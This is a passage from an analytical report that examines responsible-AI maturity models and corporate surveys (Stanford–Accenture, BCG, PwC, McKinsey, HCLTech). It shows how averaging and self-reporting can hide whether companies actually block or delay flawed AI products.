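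Dotan and colleagues expect evaluators to differ widely, so they require each one to describe the evidence behind a score. Evaluators must also distinguish between finding no evidence of an activity and finding evidence that the company doesn't do it. The scores can be averaged for each of NIST's four functions: mapping, measuring, managing and governing. A company that scores well on governing and badly on the other three may not be following its written policies.

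Only a few of the 60 statements are about product decisions. They include evaluating whether to proceed with developing or deploying a system, showing before release that it meets the company's standards, and taking it offline if serious problems appear. The company chooses those standards, and the model is designed not to score results such as how fair a product is. The hiring-tool company would therefore get the same score for measuring risk whether its impact ratio was 0.70 or 0.95. Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well while its products do harm.

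To illustrate the scoring, they rated documents that OpenAI and the language-learning company Duolingo had published in 2023. Duolingo's 18 pages of standards for its English test received a high rating for coverage, while OpenAI's 1,200-word safety statement received a low one. OpenAI had written that it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, which might have been a substantial delay, but it got little credit because it gave no details of the process. That is reasonable, but it means a company can score badly even if it has made an important release decision.

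### Two firms with the same average

Suppose an assessor rates two firms on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 4 | 2 |
| Staff training | 4 | 2 |
| Documentation | 3 | 3 |
| Bias testing | 3 | 3 |
| Reviewer's power to block a release | 1 | 5 |
| **Average** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

Firm A and Firm B each test a hiring tool and find an impact ratio of 0.70. Firm A's head of product can launch the tool anyway, but Firm B's needs the reviewer's approval.

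The average hides this because it treats good training as a substitute for the power to stop a launch. In reality, a firm has to find a problem and then act on it. Imagine a third firm that has a 90% chance of finding a serious problem but only a 10% chance of acting on what it finds, and a fourth with a 50% chance of each. Both average 50%, but their chances of finding a problem and acting on it are:

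0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The more dimensions a model has, the less each one affects the average. If a company ignored Microsoft's advice and averaged all 24 dimensions, raising one from level 1 to level 5 would add only 4 ÷ 24, or about 0.17, to its score.

### A survey of 1,000 companies

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,000 organisations, which researchers at Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture ran in February and March 2024. Respondents had to be top executives at companies with at least $499 million in annual revenue. The researchers told them that responsible AI meant developing and using AI "with good intention" to help employees, customers and society, and few executives would say that their company does the opposite.

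Each company received two scores out of 100. The organisational score covered matters such as governance, and the operational score covered specific safeguards in AI systems, such as bias mitigation. On the organisational score, 9% of companies reached the top level, compared with 0.8% on the operational score. No company reached the top level on both. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies have been better at planning responsible AI than at carrying it out.

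The scoring probably exaggerates this gap. A company could earn 25, 50 or 75 points for a partly developed organisational process, but an operational safeguard earned 100 points if it was fully in use and nothing otherwise. A company halfway through introducing everything would score about 50 for organisation and zero for operations.

Overlooking risks can also raise a company's operational score, since the researchers asked only about safeguards for risks that the executive had called relevant. A company that sells a biased hiring tool could get a high score if its executive had never considered bias, and only 29% of executives called discrimination and fairness relevant. Companies that named more risks tended to have lower operational scores. The researchers suggest that having more risks makes the work harder, but the scoring method may be part of the reason.

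### Recent surveys by consultancies

Three other consultancies have published newer results. BCG ran its 2025 survey with MIT Sloan Management Review, a business journal. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scores companies on its own maturity model, and PwC (2025) asked American business leaders to describe their companies' progress. Like Accenture, these firms sell advice on responsible AI, so they benefit from a finding that companies value it but haven't fully implemented it, though the finding may still be true.

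| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025 | 1,221 people in 70 countries | Whether the company had a responsible-AI programme, and how mature it was | 85% were implementing one, up from 52% in 2022; 25% had a fully mature one, up from 16% |
| PwC, September–October 2025 | 310 US business leaders, director level or above | Which stage the company had reached | 61% at one of the two most advanced stages |
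| McKinsey, December 2025–January 2026 | People at about 500 organisations who oversee or specialise in AI governance, risk or investment | Maturity on five dimensions | Average score of 2.3, up from 2.0 |

PwC asked leaders to name "the biggest benefits organizations can gain" from responsible AI, and 58% chose a better return on AI investment. PwC presents this as 58% saying that responsible-AI initiatives improve returns. But because the question asked what organizations can gain, a leader could choose that answer without having seen any improvement at their own company.

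PwC also asked leaders how effective their companies were in several areas. Of those at the "strategic" stage, 78% said their company was very effective at setting and communicating its priorities, compared with 35% at the less advanced "training" stage. The same people rated both their company's stage and its effectiveness, so the gap may only mean that leaders who think well of their programme rate it highly on both.

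When BCG asked who was primarily holding companies accountable for their use of AI, 87% of respondents named someone inside the company and only 7.5% named regulators. This seems to contradict the interviews with in-house ethics staff, who said that the law was their strongest argument, but both could be right. A board may demand a bias test because it fears a regulator, and an employee would then truthfully answer that the board holds the company accountable.

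### Having a process and using it

A survey can easily establish that a company has a procedure. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, 45.5% of executives said their company had an AI ethics board or something similar. This figure doesn't show whether the boards ever refuse a product, which was also unclear for the review boards in the interview studies.

Far fewer companies report specific activities than general commitments. Dotan and colleagues cite an analysis of large companies' public disclosures for 2022, in which 76% reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or "thought leadership". Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Some companies may do this work without disclosing it, but they have little reason to hide it.

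BCG similarly found in 2025 that many companies were quickly expanding policies and basic training, while testing was often underdeveloped or missing. An auditor at such a company might find a good policy but no test results to compare with it.

Executives may not know whether their staff follow a procedure. Nearly half of the executives surveyed by Reuel and colleagues saw responsible AI as a strategic tool for increasing revenue, but most of the 161 studies in the 2026 review of industry practice reported that ethics work had low priority. The findings may differ because many of the people in those studies were describing their daily work rather than their company's strategy.

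### The 76% who reported delays

HCLTech's *The AI Impact Imperatives 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring product decisions. HCLTech, a technology services company, commissioned the research firm Omdia to interview 467 senior executives online, all responsible for AI investments at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to an HCLTech press release (2026). Of these executives, 76% said responsible-AI concerns had already delayed deployments, as Ismail, who works for HCLTech, reports in *Responsible AI works best when it is designed in not added on*.

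This doesn't mean that 76% of deployments were late. The exact wording of the question is unconfirmed, but if one delay was enough for a yes, delays could be fairly rare. Suppose a company deploys 20 AI systems and each has a 7% chance of delay, independently of the others. The chance of at least one delay is:

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77

The delays did not necessarily come from audits, either. HCLTech discusses governance concerns together with security vulnerabilities, so some executives may have been thinking of security threats and others of slow paperwork. Ismail describes a bank whose manual procedures had slowed its approvals, and quotes HCLTech's head of responsible AI, Heather Domin, as saying that companies leave governance until "the end instead of during the design phase". A product waiting for approval may launch late even if nobody found a fault or changed anything.

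In the 2024 survey by Reuel and colleagues, only 13.4% of executives said that responsible AI was slowing innovation and time to market. The two results may be compatible, because an executive could remember one delay and still think that responsible AI doesn't slow the company down in general. Companies were also deploying far more AI by 2026.

HCLTech argues that companies can avoid delays by building governance into their systems from the start, and it sells that service. Even so, its survey is reasonable evidence that worries about safety, security or ethics have affected launch dates at many large companies. A more useful survey would also ask what caused the latest delay and whether the product had changed by launch.

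### Whether higher scores mean fewer harms

None of these surveys compared companies' maturity scores with what they later cancelled, restricted or withdrew. There is slightly more evidence about harm, mostly from McKinsey. *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, the previous edition of its survey, covered more than 750 leaders. Among companies that had invested in responsible AI, 22% reported fewer AI incidents as a benefit. That was their own impression, and McKinsey didn't compare their incident records with those of companies that hadn't invested.

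Between that survey and the 2026 one, the average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3, while the share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at about 8%. Greater maturity may still have prevented some incidents. Companies were using more AI, so a steady share could mean fewer incidents per system, and better monitoring could have uncovered incidents previously missed. In a survey of 500 organisations, 8% is also only 40, and the margin of error is more than two percentage points either way. The two maturity averages aren't fully comparable either, because McKinsey had added a dimension for controls on AI agents.

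Any link between maturity and harm could exist because harm leads companies to adopt ethics procedures. A company whose hiring tool causes a scandal might appoint an ethics board, train its staff and score 4 the following year, while a company that has never had a scandal might still score 2. Someone comparing the two would find more past harm at the more mature company, even if its new procedures work well.

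McKinsey found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI had higher maturity scores and were far more likely to report that AI had raised their operating profit by more than 5%. McKinsey concludes that the spending helps companies profit from AI, but companies that already profit from AI can also afford to spend more on responsible AI.

McKinsey's most relevant result for audits is that organisations that made someone clearly responsible for the work, such as an AI governance specialist or an internal audit and ethics team, scored 2.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for those without a clear owner. This fits the interview evidence that findings get lost when nobody has authority over them. But governance is one of the dimensions in the score, so a company with a clear owner may score higher partly by definition.

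Reuel and colleagues found that companies facing more regulation scored lower on both of the study's scales. They suggest that regulation and risk make the work more complicated. Alternatively, executives who have had to study the law may judge their own companies more strictly. Because the companies rated themselves, the survey can't show whether lower scores reflect worse performance or greater awareness of faults.

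Researchers could test maturity models by scoring companies first and recording their decisions over the following year. They could ask the reviewer and the head of product at each company what it did with the last five products in which a review found a serious problem. They should interview the two separately and check their answers against release records. If companies that scored high on blocking power launched fewer flawed products than the rest, but companies that scored high on training launched just as many, the models' designers would know to give blocking power more weight.
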